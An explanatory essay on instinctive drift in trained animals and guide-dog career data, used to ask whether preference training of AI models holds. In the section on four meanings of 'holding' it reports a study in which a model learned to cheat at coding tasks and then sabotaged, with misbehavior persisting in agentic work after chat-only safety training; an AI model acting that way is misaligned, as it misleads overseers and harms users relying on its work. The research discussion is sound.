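# Guide, detection and working animals as evidence that trained behavior can hold

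## Instinctive drift and the question it raises

Working animals include guide dogs, which lead blind people through traffic, and detection dogs, which search luggage, vehicles and buildings for explosives or drugs. Trainers teach much of this work by operant conditioning, which changes how often an animal does something by controlling what follows it, usually with a reward. The psychologist B. F. Skinner developed the method on laboratory rats and pigeons. In 1947 two of his former graduate students, Keller and Marian Breland, opened Animal Behavior Enterprises, a company that used the method to train animals for shows, advertisers and others.

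Fourteen years later, in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), the couple reported that some of their animals learned a task well and then slid back toward their species' instinctive behavior, even though they got less food as a result. The couple called this instinctive drift. The finding now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence, because developers train AI models by strengthening the outputs that people like, and that training might wear away in a similar way. Working dogs are evidence that such training can last, since they learn by the same method and people trust them with their lives for years. How do these dogs differ from the Brelands' animals, and would the difference carry over to an AI model?

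### How operant conditioning works

A dog that gets a piece of meat for sitting will sit more often. The meat is the reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behavior before it more frequent. Ivan Pavlov studied a simpler kind of learning, in which a signal such as a bell comes before food whatever the dog does. *A primer on operant conditioning* distinguishes this signal from an operant cue, which predicts that a consequence will follow only if the animal performs a particular act.

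Trainers cannot reward an act that an animal never performs, so they build up difficult acts in small steps. They reward any behavior slightly closer to the target, wait until the animal does it reliably, and then require a little more. Skinner called this shaping. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* reports that zoo keepers have used it to get blood samples from grizzly bears and to get antelope to walk into crates.

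Teaching an animal in steps is much faster than waiting for it to stumble on a whole sequence of acts. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) shows that the number of attempts needed to learn a sequence of l acts, with m possible acts at each step, grows as m^l without a trainer but only as l × m when a trainer teaches one act at a time. With ten possible acts and a sequence of four, that is 10,000 versus 40, each multiplied by the number of trials it takes to learn a single rewarded act. The steps join up through conditioned reinforcement, in which anything that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself. A dog that has often heard a click just before a treat will work to hear the click.

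Trainers also decide how often to reward the animal. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on the number of responses, such as one piece of food for every four coins. On an interval schedule, the animal earns food with its first response after a certain period. *BEP-IM*, a 2026 paper on incentives for drivers who gather sensor data, repeats the standard view that rewarding a behavior occasionally sustains it better than rewarding it every time.

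When the reward stops altogether, the behavior fades, which psychologists call extinction. Some trace of the learning survives, and if the reward returns, the animal usually picks the behavior up again much faster than it did originally, according to *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia*. The Brelands' training in psychology had prepared them for extinction, but their raccoon, pigs and chickens failed while the food was still on offer.

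### The raccoon, the pigs and the chickens

By 1961 the Brelands had an animal-training business and had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They chose their examples of failure "more or less at random" from many such cases.

The raccoon was tame, had a good appetite and learned quickly. The Brelands wanted it to drop coins into a 5-inch metal box, for a display of a raccoon saving its money. It picked up a coin easily but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food. When the Brelands began requiring two coins per reward, the raccoon spent seconds, even minutes, rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food, and the Brelands abandoned the display. Raccoons handle food this way in nature, and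 the Brelands suggested that the rubbing might strip the shell from a crayfish.

The pigs had to carry large wooden coins several feet to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for one reward. At first a pig would eagerly carry one coin after another. Over weeks or months it slowed down. It dropped the coin on the way, pushed it along the ground with its snout, picked it up, tossed it in the air and dropped it again. The Brelands suspected that the pig was not hungry enough, so they made it much hungrier, but the behavior grew stronger. In the end a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food for the day. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

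To work a toy dispenser, a hen pulled a rubber loop, which sent a plastic capsule down a 16-inch slide, then pecked the capsule once or twice to knock it off the end to the customer. About 20% of the chickens failed. After a few correct pecks they began to seize the capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor, as chickens do to break open seed pods or kill insects. Some dragged in more than half of their capsules, though they got no food for it. The Brelands write that the rest mastered the job quickly, which doesn't quite fit their statement a few lines later that "most" chickens began grabbing and shaking once the capsules came rolling toward them. Presumably many hens grabbed a capsule now and then, and a fifth did it so often that they were useless for the exhibit.

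These are practitioners' observations, made without controls and mostly without counts. The 20% is the only failure rate in the three cases. The raccoon was a single animal, and the paper doesn't give the number of pigs. It also doesn't show how common drift was among the 6,000 animals.

### The principle and its condition

Breland and Breland generalized from these cases that an animal with strong instinctive behaviors close to the trained act will drift toward those behaviors as the routine continues, even if this delays or forfeits the reward. Their shorter version, "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior", omits the condition and makes the claim sound universal.

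Drift depends on how strong an instinct is and how close it is to the trained task. The hens that attacked capsules had no trouble pulling the rubber loop, and they almost never attacked a capsule while the trainers were still placing it by hand and it lay still. Drift affected only the step that put a small moving object in front of a bird expecting food. The Brelands offered no way to measure an instinct's strength or closeness to the task beforehand, and a trainer who sees drift can always name an instinct afterwards. They advised studying the species first, including its instincts and evolutionary history.

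Later writers have tried to explain why an animal's trained behavior can get worse even when it is rewarded. *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* attributes drift to the food itself, which brings out food-getting behaviors, such as the raccoon's washing, whether or not they earn any food. That would fit the pigs, which rooted more when they were hungrier.

Enquist and colleagues reproduced the raccoon in a simple learning model. The simulated animal keeps an estimate, v, of what each act is worth in each situation, and corrects the estimate after every try:

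change in v = α × (u + w − v)

Here u is the inborn value of whatever comes next (high for food), w is the value the next situation has acquired because food tends to follow it, and α sets the speed of learning. The animal chooses each act with probability proportional to e^(βv). The modelers set β to 1 for almost every act, but to 3 for keeping hold of the coin, to represent an inborn bias toward holding on to food.

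At first the bias has no effect, because holding a coin has no value to triple. As the animal learns that the coin leads to food, having a coin becomes valuable in its own right, and the bias triples the attraction of keeping it. If depositing the coin has reached a value of 1.5 and keeping it a value of 1, and the animal has only these two options, the bias raises its chance of keeping the coin from 38% to 82%, although it still values depositing more. The simulated raccoon learned fast and later clung to its coin, much as the real one did. Enquist and colleagues chose the factor of three by hand, so the model is not a measurement of real raccoons. It does show that ordinary learning plus a bias is enough to produce drift, and that drift can begin because the training worked.

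Operant learning can also modify innate behavior, as it has in the fruit fly studies that *Anti-instinctive Learning Behavior Revealed by Locomotion-Triggered Mild Heat Stress in Drosophila* reviews. Sometimes it is easier to change the equipment. *A Touchscreen Device for Behavioral Testing in Pigs* describes a first device that was lost to rooting pigs and a redesign that solved part of the problem by keeping the animals from getting under the screen. The Brelands never gave up on operant conditioning, though some behaviorists, at first including Skinner, read their paper as a defection. Marian Breland rejected that reading in a 2001 interview on CattleDog Publishing's website, saying the point was that people had forgotten how to look at other animals and see what they were doing.

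### Preference training

Large language models, the AI models behind today's chatbots, are trained in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents, so it can continue almost any text, kind or vicious. Developers then adjust it toward the answers they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this later stage as reinforcing helpful, accurate responses and making harmful ones less likely.

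Preference training is the part of the later stage that uses ratings, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) describes it, people rank the model's outputs, and developers train a separate reward model on the rankings. They then fine-tune the language model, which means continuing its training with a narrower goal, in this case earning high scores from the reward model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) covers a variant in which another AI model judges the outputs against written rules and replaces some or all of the human raters.

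RLHF plainly resembles animal training, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal scholar's account of RLHF, makes the comparison directly: "Think operant conditioning like a mouse in a maze." The Brelands' work on instinctive drift is relevant because pre-training is a natural candidate for the role of instinct. It happens before preference training and uses far more data, and preference training adjusts its results without replacing them.

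There is some evidence that language models are pulled back toward their pre-trained behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training began safer but deteriorated faster. Most of the decline came early, and the models then settled close to their pre-trained behavior. The early decline was also steeper in larger models, in a comparison of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), though all of these are tiny by 2026 standards. A bigger reservation is that Ji and colleagues had to train the models in the opposite direction to bring the old behavior back. The Brelands' pigs drifted while every coin they deposited still counted toward a meal, so an animal trainer would call what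 happened to the language models retraining.

### Four meanings of "holding"

Trained behavior can hold in four separate senses, and an animal may succeed in one and fail in another. The simplest is lasting over time, meaning that the animal still does the job years after learning it. The pigs failed in this sense after weeks of excellent work.

Trained behavior can also hold in the sense that the error rate on each occasion is low. For an animal that searches, measuring this takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of targets that the animal, or the animal and its handler as a team, reports. The handler is the person who works with the animal and interprets its behavior. The false alert rate is the share of places without a target that the animal or team reports as having one. If 20 suitcases contain explosives and a dog finds 18, its hit rate is 90%. If it also alerts at 50 of 1,000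 harmless suitcases, its false alert rate is 5%. Neither number is much use without the other, since a dog that alerts at everything has a perfect hit rate.

Trained behavior can also fail when conditions change. The Brelands trained chickens to pull a loop that swung a toy bat, then run to the other end of the cage for food if the ball reached the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage for a photography session, the chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction, although they had never had access to it before. The Brelands had to put the cage back. The training had looked complete because the cage kept the birds away from the ball. AI researchers have found the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment on a model that learned to cheat in coding tasks and then behaved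 badly in other ways, including sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its chat answers look fine, but the bad behavior persisted when the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of answering questions.

Finally, behavior can hold without supervision, when nobody is there to notice a mistake, correct it or withhold the reward. Long service does not establish this, because a dog may work well for years with a handler who corrects it every day. Supervision does not guarantee good behavior either, since the raccoon rubbed its coins in front of its trainers.

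### Three positions

One view is that skilled trainers can manage the drift the Brelands found by choosing acts that suit the species and breeding from the animals that do the work best. An online essay, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, applies this idea to AI, arguing that training a model for a task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Working dogs are the obvious evidence that drift can be managed, provided that their reliability comes from training and breeding.

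A more cautious reading is that the dogs' record is real but owes much to their limited abilities and close human supervision. A raccoon that will not let go of a coin only ruins a display, but a much stronger or cleverer animal, or one that worked alone, could do real damage by drifting. *Alignment as Institutional Design* raises a parallel worry about RLHF, that some of its properties become limitations as AI systems become more capable and autonomous. If the cautious reading is right, animals that are more powerful or less closely supervised should be less reliable, and their records can be checked for this.

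Others doubt that we can learn much about AI from animals either way. Rooting is innate in pigs, and anyone who studies pigs can describe it in advance. Nobody has identified an equivalent in a language model with the same confidence. The RLHF Book, a guide to preference training, treats it as an open question whether the later stage of training hides a stable agent, selects one of many characters the model can play, or creates a new one. Without a stable agent underneath, it is hard to say what a model would drift back to. This objection applies to the guide dog as evidence about AI as much as to the raccoon.

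## How the Brelands built a business despite drift

Keller and Marian Breland kept training animals for a living after they published their paper on drift, and their company continued for more than two decades after Keller's death in 1965. During World War II, they had helped Skinner teach pigeons to steer bombs by pecking at an image of the target. No pigeon ever guided a real bomb, but the birds did well in simulations, which gave the couple the idea that the training method might earn money outside the laboratory.

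The Brelands had trained 6,000 animals of 38 species by 1961. In *Animal Training*, a talk about his career, Bob Bailey counts over 15,000 animals and 140 species by 1984. Bailey joined the company in 1965, became its general manager and married Marian Breland in 1976. At its height the business employed more than 40 people, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *A Brief History*, and trained up to 1,000 animals on a given day, according to CattleDog Publishing.

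The 1961 paper doesn't suggest that the Brelands were about to give up their trade. They wrote that their examples were "not to disparage the use of conditioning techniques". They criticized three assumptions they thought behaviorists had made without noticing: that an animal arrives at the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that a trainer can attach any response to any signal about equally well. In her 2001 interview, Marian denied that they had abandoned operant conditioning. She thought Keller was outspoken and had probably said things that people took the wrong way, and she said they had made up with Skinner.

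### Shows that ran on coins

In 1955 the Brelands opened the IQ Zoo in Hot Springs, Arkansas, where visitors paid 5 to 25 cents to set off an animal's act. Most of the exhibits were mechanical and needed little or no human contact once the animal had learned its act, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *IQ Zoo*.

The dancing chicken was one of the Brelands' best-known acts. A door opened and a bantam walked about three feet from its compartment to a small box, where it pulled a rubber loop that started a four-note tune. It then stepped onto an 18-inch disc, which closed a timer switch, and scratched at the disc for 15 seconds at about two scratches a second. An automatic feeder then released food in the compartment, and the bird shut the door by going in to eat. Breland and Breland report that a chicken could make over 10,000 scratches in a working day of about three hours. At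 30 scratches a show, that is more than 330 shows, or about one every half minute.

The birds also coped with distraction. Time's *I.Q. Zoo*, a magazine profile of the business, describes how a properly trained baseball hen performs in a department-store window and ignores the traffic noise and applause. Bailey says the company's animals would work for any handler, partly because they had had many trainers.

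These coin-operated displays worked without a person watching, but the machine did much of what a supervisor would do. It signaled the bird to start and released food only after the bird had done its part, so a chicken that wandered off the disc got nothing. The displays are therefore good evidence that an animal can repeat a short act thousands of times without a trainer in the room, but weak evidence about what it would do if nothing checked its work.

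Popular accounts also make the animals sound cleverer and more independent than they were. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, a raccoon named Rufus dropped a small basketball through a hoop, counted his baskets and came back for his reward after four. Preston Higgins, who worked at the zoo in 1961, gives a different account in a comment on the same page. The audience chose a number from one to three, and the guide kept his right hand on his hip until Rufus was supposed to stop shooting. After every basket, Rufus turned to check the hand. When the guide lowered it, Rufus went over for his banana.

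### Fitting the act to the animal

Keller Breland told Time that a trainer could teach almost any trick, as long as the act stayed "within the known limitations of the given species". In practice, this meant starting from something the animal already did. Ducks dabble for food, and a duck dabbling over the strings of a guitar appears to be playing it. The University of Central Arkansas' *Evolutionary Influences*, a teaching page on the company's work, notes that the IQ Zoo's animals seldom learned behaviors that were new to them. Keller also wanted to use this idea to reform American zoos. Time describes his plan, in which a visitor could put a nickel in a slot to see a hippo plunge into its pool, or a quarter to see a lion leap on a fake gazelle.

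The Brelands' company used machinery to do what its animals could not. In its tic-tac-toe game, customers played against a chicken and usually lost. A computer chose each move and a light showed the bird where to peck, according to the Star Tribune's *Why did the chicken win the game?*, so the chicken did not need to know how to play.

Sometimes the Brelands changed the show to suit what the animals were doing. They designed the dancing chicken's platform for a display in which a bird had to stand still for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half of the chickens began to scratch at the platform instead, and the longer the wait, the more persistently they scratched. Another quarter or so took up other habits, such as pecking at spots. Since the Brelands couldn't get the chickens to stand still, they added a jukebox and sold the scratching as a dance. This worked because the timer needed only the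 bird's weight on the disc, so a chicken that scratched used more effort but still got its food.

Scratching happened to be compatible with the reward, but chasing a baseball was not. The Brelands relied on a cage to prevent the chasing, and they had to put it back after the photography session. Training had not weakened the hens' urge to go after the ball, and the cage only kept them from acting on it.

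The capsule-vending chicken had to touch the capsule to deliver it, and a fifth of the birds could not resist pounding it on the floor. The University of Central Arkansas' *Vending Chicken* describes another version of the exhibit, in which the bird pecked a disk or pulled a loop and a device delivered a postcard to the customer. Nothing rolled toward the bird for it to grab, so this design removed the trigger for drift, whether or not the company had that in mind.

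When none of this helped, the company could drop the act or try another species. It gave up on the raccoon's piggy bank, but it trained rabbits to deposit coins, according to the University of Akron's *ABE Collection at the Center for the History of Psychology*. One of them, Buck Bunny, advertised a savings bank in a television commercial that ran for about twenty years. The commercial replayed one good filmed performance, so it isn't evidence of how long a rabbit would keep depositing coins. Among the failures they did not describe in detail, Breland and Breland also list rabbits that would not go to the feeder and cats that would not leave it.

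### Overtraining, records and the people

Bailey says that the Brelands produced reliable behavior by overtraining, or having an animal practice an act long after it had learned it. Trainers now call the result fluency. The Brelands also rewarded animals only some of the time, perhaps for every third or fourth success.

Overtraining probably explains why the hen ignored traffic, but it is hard to see how it could cure drift. The pigs started well and went wrong after weeks or months of practice, and the Brelands' general principle is that drift sets in "after continued running". In Enquist and colleagues' learning model, more learning brings out the raccoon's bias. More practice with the wooden coins would presumably have made the pigs root more.

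Bailey gives much of the credit to the trainers. He quotes Keller Breland as saying that training the animals was easy and training the people was hard. New staff worked for at least a year before they could train an animal, even under supervision. They spent much of that time feeding and cleaning up after the animals under a former marine named Greg Wiley, and the less keen ones left. Almost none had a college degree. Those who stayed might train a dozen chickens at once, often on different behaviors, and had to keep records. The company also taught its clients' trainers.

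Good records should help with drift because it is gradual. A trainer who timed each pig would see it take longer with its coins every week, long before it stopped earning enough to eat. But the Brelands could not solve the problem just by noticing it. When they saw the pigs slow down, they made them hungrier, and the pigs rooted more.

The Brelands' company spent 10% to 20% of its gross income on developing new methods and paid bonuses to trainers who found faster or more accurate ones. Over ten years it halved the time needed to train a dancing chicken. In one early experiment, a pig had to cross 40 or 50 feet to reach its food, and it worked much faster when the trainers played a sound as soon as it had done its job. Bailey sums up the approach as "You get what you reinforce, not what you want." That rule helps trainers avoid reinforcing the wrong behavior by accident, but it doesn't explain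 why the raccoon rubbed its coins, since nobody was rewarding it for that.

In the lecture slides *Brief Operant Conditioning*, Bailey describes the company's product as a "system" made up of animals, staff, equipment and procedures. Visitors to the I.Q. Zoo saw a talented chicken, but the product also included the box, which was designed around chickens.

### Can trainers see drift coming?

The Brelands mostly learned about drift by running into it. Trainers would do much better if they could predict which acts would go wrong, and psychologists have since worked out part of how to do this in the laboratory.

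Their main idea is that an animal in one of these displays learns two things at once. It learns that dropping the coin brings food, which is operant conditioning. It also learns that coins come before food, much as Pavlov's dogs learned about the bell, and starts to treat the coin as something to eat. The two lessons can lead to different behavior.

Burgos (2015), in *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model*, reviews two sets of experiments on the idea that animals drift because they treat an object as food. In 1978 Robert Boakes and colleagues trained rats to pick up ball bearings and drop them into a hole for food or water. Many of the rats were slow to let go and tried to chew the balls first. They tended to take longer when working for food than for water, and with nylon balls than with steel ones. The food result fits the idea, though the difference was smaller than its simplest version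 predicts.

Two other results limit what a trainer could predict from this work. According to the original abstract, reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *A study of misbehavior*, changing the rats' hunger or thirst had no detectable effect on how long they took, whereas the Brelands' pigs got worse with hunger. Boakes and colleagues also could not explain why earlier experiments with tokens as rewards had not reported the same trouble.

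In 1982 William Timberlake and colleagues paired a ball bearing with food without requiring the rats to do anything, and the rats still handled it much as they would handle food. Rats that had to touch the ball to earn their food gnawed, pawed and carried it, which delayed the reward. The researchers noted that such behavior could also help the trained act or leave it unaffected. Burgos later built a simulated neural network for each of these three cases and found the most interference in the one meant to represent food. He had wired that network so that food-related behavior suppressed the trained response, so the result mostly confirms that the explanation is consistent.

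Chickens seem to fit this account. They scratch while waiting for food, which does no harm on a platform, but they pound a capsule placed in front of them, so the customer doesn't get it. A trainer can therefore ask what the species does with things that signal food, and whether the act would still work if the animal did that.

The account depends on food-related behavior being predictable. Skinner had suggested otherwise in 1948, after giving hungry pigeons food at fixed intervals whatever they did. Each bird developed its own ritual, and Skinner concluded that food strengthened whatever the bird happened to be doing when the food came. He called this superstition, and the Brelands conceded that it might explain the dancing chicken. If Skinner was right, nobody could predict what an animal would start doing while it waited for food.

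Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's test with a few pigeons and recorded each bird's behavior second by second. Just after being fed, the birds did various things, such as turning in circles or flapping. As the next feeding approached, nearly all of them were pecking, and the pattern changed little when pecking became a requirement. So the behavior just before food was mostly the way pigeons naturally feed. The paper also describes a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams in which pigeons pecked at a lit key that signaled food, even though each peck turned off the light and cancelled the meal. This is a very clear case of drift, and it happened without a trainer. Skinner's idea of accidental reinforcement also doesn't easily explain why more than half of the Brelands' chickens did the same dance.

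Nobody in these studies had to predict drift from an animal's natural history before seeing it. Timberlake and Washburne (1989), in *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey*, came closest. They used published field reports to rank seven rodent species by how much moving prey each eats in the wild. Then they dropped a live cricket into the cages of six laboratory-raised adults of each species, almost none of which had encountered one before. All six grasshopper mice, the most carnivorous species, killed the cricket and began eating it within nine seconds on average. The cotton rats, ranked lowest, did not move toward it.

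Next, they rolled ball bearings past four new animals of each species. The more carnivorous species approached and touched the bearings more, and often handled them the way they handled crickets. The ranking from the field reports correlated with the rankings on the bearing measures at between 0.75 and 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The California mouse was hard to place, and moving it from second to fourth lowered three of the correlations to about 0.7, which is not statistically significant with only seven species.

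This partly answers the complaint that a trainer can always name an instinct after the fact, because the field reports came first and predicted which animals would treat a steel ball as prey. However, Timberlake and Washburne were measuring interest in the ball, and in part of the experiment the animals got food for touching it, where a strong hunting instinct would help. The same instinct would presumably interfere if the task were to give the ball up, so a trainer needs to know the task as well as the species. A trainer also can't use a ranking of species to predict which fifth of the chickens will start pounding capsules.

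### The missing failure rates

The totals cited for the company's success come from the company itself. *Marian Breland Bailey*, an admiring profile by Cook-Hasley and Wiebers, repeats the figures of 140 species and 15,000 animals and cites the Baileys' own website. The University of Akron's *Training the Animals* gives "over sixty" species, while the University of Central Arkansas gives over 150. Whichever figures are right, they count animals trained, so an animal that learned an act and then drifted away from it would count as much as one that performed for years.

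No overall failure rate seems to have survived, if the company ever calculated one. A fire in 1989 destroyed many of its records. The 1961 paper gives figures for particular acts. A fifth of the chickens failed at the capsule machine, and roughly three-quarters of the birds on the platform added some behavior they had not been trained to do.

Some evidence that the shows worked comes from people other than the Brelands. General Mills, a food company that also sold animal feed, was a frequent client and at one point had 250 of their animals on the road. It would hardly have kept paying for shows that usually went wrong. A visitor who watched a dancing chicken outside a Little Rock grocery store in the 1950s recalls, in a comment on the Encyclopedia of Arkansas page, that it never failed or varied. This is one childhood memory of one bird, but it is what one would expect if the displays worked.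 A bad show at the IQ Zoo also cost a visitor 25 cents at most, and the Brelands could presumably put in another chicken, so the business could survive a failure rate that would be unacceptable in an animal responsible for someone's life.

The bigger problem for the trainers' case is that much of their success came from changing the task. The cage and the postcard machine did not change the chickens' instincts, and training a rabbit to deposit coins did not fix the raccoon's behavior. Overtraining and careful rewards did change the animal, but there is no sign that they ever got a drifting pig back to work. The record supports the claim that a skilled trainer who can choose the act, the species and the equipment can get reliable behavior for years, but it gives much less support to the claim that training can make an animal do a fixed job against a strong instinct.

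The company could choose freely which animal did which trick because an audience doesn't much care whether a raccoon or a rabbit puts the coin in the bank. A guide dog school has to teach what a blind person needs on the street, and can choose only the dog. Keller Breland also thought dogs were a special case. He told Time that most of his animals would do nothing for praise, but that dogs are social by nature and will work for a person's approval.

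## How guide dogs perform over a working life

A guide dog walks a little ahead of its handler in a harness and steers the pair around obstacles on the ground and overhead. It stops at curbs and warns of steps and other changes in level. The handler chooses the route and has to know the way, work out what kind of intersection lies ahead and decide when to say "Forward".

The Seeing Eye, an American guide dog school founded in 1929, says on its page *Seeing Eye Dogs* that its dogs learn to ignore commands that would endanger the handler, such as crossing against traffic or stepping off an empty subway platform. Guide dog schools call this intelligent disobedience.

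### How a dog learns to refuse

Schools teach dogs to refuse unsafe commands through ordinary operant conditioning. The Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) explains that trainers begin once the dog can walk in harness, stop at curbs and ignore distractions. They then stage hazards, such as a car that backs up without warning or a sudden drop in the ground. If the handler tells the dog to go and it correctly refuses, it gets praise and a reward. The dog learns that obeying "Forward" is rewarded when the road is clear and that staying put is rewarded when a car is coming.

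The handler has to keep up the dog's traffic training after it leaves school. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a lecture for the school's handlers, recommends an exercise about once per walk. The handler stops at a quiet side street, waits for a car to come along the near side, and says "Forward" just before the car pulls across their path. The dog should stay where it is and get gentle praise. If it starts to move, the handler checks it with the harness and says "No, watch!" If the dog begins to balk at curbs, the handler stops the exercise for a few days. Pilot Dogs forbids handlers to rehearse with traffic on the far side of the road, because they would have to walk into the street to do it.

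A handler can also undo the training by accident. If someone habitually steps off the curb while saying "Forward", or pushes the dog into the road, the dog learns that the handler wants instant movement and stops checking for cars. The handler has taught the dog the wrong thing, so this isn't instinctive drift.

Pilot Dogs reports that most dogs keep their traffic responses very well throughout their careers, but gives no figures. It also warns that dogs don't know cars are dangerous and that a correct response "can never be guaranteed". The handler is responsible for choosing a safe moment to cross, and the dog is there in case the handler doesn't hear a car.

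### From puppy to partner

The British charity Guide Dogs, one of the world's largest trainers of working dogs, takes its animals through five stages, according to *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs* (Caron-Lormier, Harvey and colleagues, 2016). The charity breeds most of the dogs itself and gets the puppies used to people and everyday surroundings. At eight weeks a puppy goes to live with a volunteer, who raises it until it is 12 to 14 months old. It then moves into kennels for early training in basic guiding, and at 18 months starts advanced training. At about 20 months it trains with the blind or partially sighted person it will work for. Dogs that complete all five stages qualify, usually at about two years old.

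Schools follow up after placing a dog. The International Guide Dog Federation (IGDF), which sets standards for schools, reports that its members had 18,978 dogs at work at the end of 2025 and made 18,909 follow-up visits that year. That is about one visit per dog, though dogs with problems presumably got more.

When a British handler reports a problem, an instructor assesses it with the handler. If training can fix the problem, as it often can with barking or not coming when called, the dog stays in work. If the dog could work for someone with different needs or a different home, the charity retrains it and gives it a new handler. Otherwise, several staff members decide with the handler whether to withdraw the dog, weighing people's safety, the dog's welfare and its ability to work.

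A withdrawal is a failure that the school couldn't repair, so a dog whose guiding slipped in its fourth year and recovered after extra lessons counts as a success. The records can show that trained behavior lasts for years with regular maintenance, but not how much maintenance it took.

### Twenty years of British dogs

Caron-Lormier and colleagues studied 7,770 dogs that had qualified, worked with a handler, and either retired because of old age or left work because of their behavior between 1994 and 2013. Of these, 6,465 (83%) retired, typically after eight and a half years in harness. The charity withdrew the other 1,305 (17%), for these reasons:

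| Main reason for leaving work | Dogs | Share of all 7,770 | Median years worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental anxiety | 321 | 4.1% | 3.2 |
| Willingness or confidence | 311 | 4.0% | 4.4 |
| Fear or aggression | 226 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| Social behavior | 144 | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Chasing | 128 | 1.6% | 2.0 |
| Attentiveness | 76 | 1.0% | 2.3 |
| Distraction | 63 | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| Excitability | 36 | 0.5% | 2.6 |
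| Retired | 6,465 | 83.2% | 8.5 |

The 83% leaves out every dog whose health failed before retirement age. *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors* (Caron-Lormier, Harvey and colleagues, 2016) added 1,219 of those dogs, along with five behavioral cases that the first paper had excluded, for a total of 8,994. Both papers describe the split among all qualified dogs as about 70% retired, 14% withdrawn for health and 16% withdrawn for behavior. The counts in the second paper give slightly better figures of 71.9%, 13.5% and 14.5%. The 70% is lower than the 83% because it includes the dogs withdrawn for health in the denominator, not because the dogs behaved differently.

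Behavioral withdrawals lose more working time per dog than medical ones because they happen earlier. Dogs withdrawn for behavior had worked 1,152 days on average, compared with 2,001 for dogs withdrawn for health and 3,103 for dogs that retired. A behavioral withdrawal therefore lost about 63% of a normal career. Since 14.5% of dogs were withdrawn for behavior, the charity lost 9% of the working time it would have had if every dog had retired normally. The same calculation for health gives 5%. The total loss averaged 14% over the twenty years, ranging from 20% in 1996 to 9% in 2005 and 2010.

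German shepherds did worse than the other main breeds. About 70% of the 286 shepherds in the first paper reached retirement, compared with 84% of the 2,877 Labradors. Caron-Lormier and colleagues report that shepherds were 57% less likely to reach retirement, but that figure compares odds (2.3 to 1 against 5.4 to 1). Their chance of reaching retirement was 14 percentage points lower. Fear or aggression ended the careers of 12% of the shepherds and 2% of the Labradors. Shepherds were also more likely to leave for chasing, though that finding rests on 11 dogs. They were less likely to lose their willingness to work, which only three of them did.

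The shepherds look even worse once health is included. In the second paper, 200 of 427 shepherds (47%) retired, compared with 73% of Labradors. Guide dog schools now breed few shepherds, which made up 282 of the 7,923 puppies that IGDF members produced in 2025.

### Is there drift in these numbers?

A guide dog walks past temptations on the street, such as cats, other dogs and dropped food, for years. If the Brelands' principle applied to guide dogs, their guiding would gradually give way to what dogs do by nature.

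Chasing, the category closest to instinctive drift, ended the careers of only 128 dogs. Adding the dogs that left for distraction or poor attention brings the total to 267, or 3.4%. Chasing may not always be drift. Caron-Lormier and colleagues point out that a dog may chase out of play, excitement or aggression as well as from an urge to hunt.

The timing doesn't fit the Brelands' pattern well either. Their pigs began well and got worse with practice, so a similar process in guide dogs should cause more trouble in the sixth year than in the first. But half of the dogs withdrawn for chasing had left within about two years, and fear and aggression ended careers even sooner. Most dogs were still working in the later years, so withdrawals fell because the risk fell, not just because fewer dogs were left to fail. Caron-Lormier and colleagues put the turning point for most behavioral problems at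 around two and a half years after qualification.

The dates show only when the charity gave up on a dog, and the problem may have begun much earlier. The data also can't distinguish a slow decline from a single bad event, such as an attack by another dog. Two years is a long time compared with the Brelands' pigs, which went wrong within weeks or months. A few susceptible dogs may drift over a year or two, while the rest never would. That would look much like the capsule-vending chickens, of which a fifth never learned the job and the rest did.

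Loss of willingness to work ended more than twice as many careers as chasing. The median dog in this group had worked 4.4 years, about half a normal career, as one would expect if the risk stayed roughly level throughout. The cause may be closer to extinction, if handlers reward their dogs less generously over the years than the trainers did, or it may be undiagnosed pain. *Paving the Path Toward Retirement for Assistance Animals* lists slowing down as a sign of joint and muscle disease, which is the most common medical reason for guide dogs to retire early. Instinct is a less obvious explanation here than it is for chasing. The British records don't show which explanation is right.

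One reason for the low rate of chasing may be that guiding never requires the dog to handle something that signals food and then give it up, which is what the raccoon and the pigs failed to do. A dog can ignore a cat across the street and still do everything the job requires.

### Bad dogs and bad matches in New Zealand

The British study records only how a career ended. For *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching* (2016), Lloyd, Budge and colleagues asked 50 handlers in New Zealand about every guide dog they had ever had, 118 in all. At the time, 39 of the dogs were still working, 32 had retired, four had died in accidents, and 43 (36%) had gone back to the school before retirement age.

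That 36% isn't comparable with the British figures because it counts partnerships, so a dog that failed with one person and did well with the next still adds a return. It is also probably too low, because some of the 39 dogs still working might yet be returned, and handlers were already considering it for five of them. Among the 79 partnerships that had ended, 54% ended in a return, but that figure is too high because short partnerships are overrepresented in that group.

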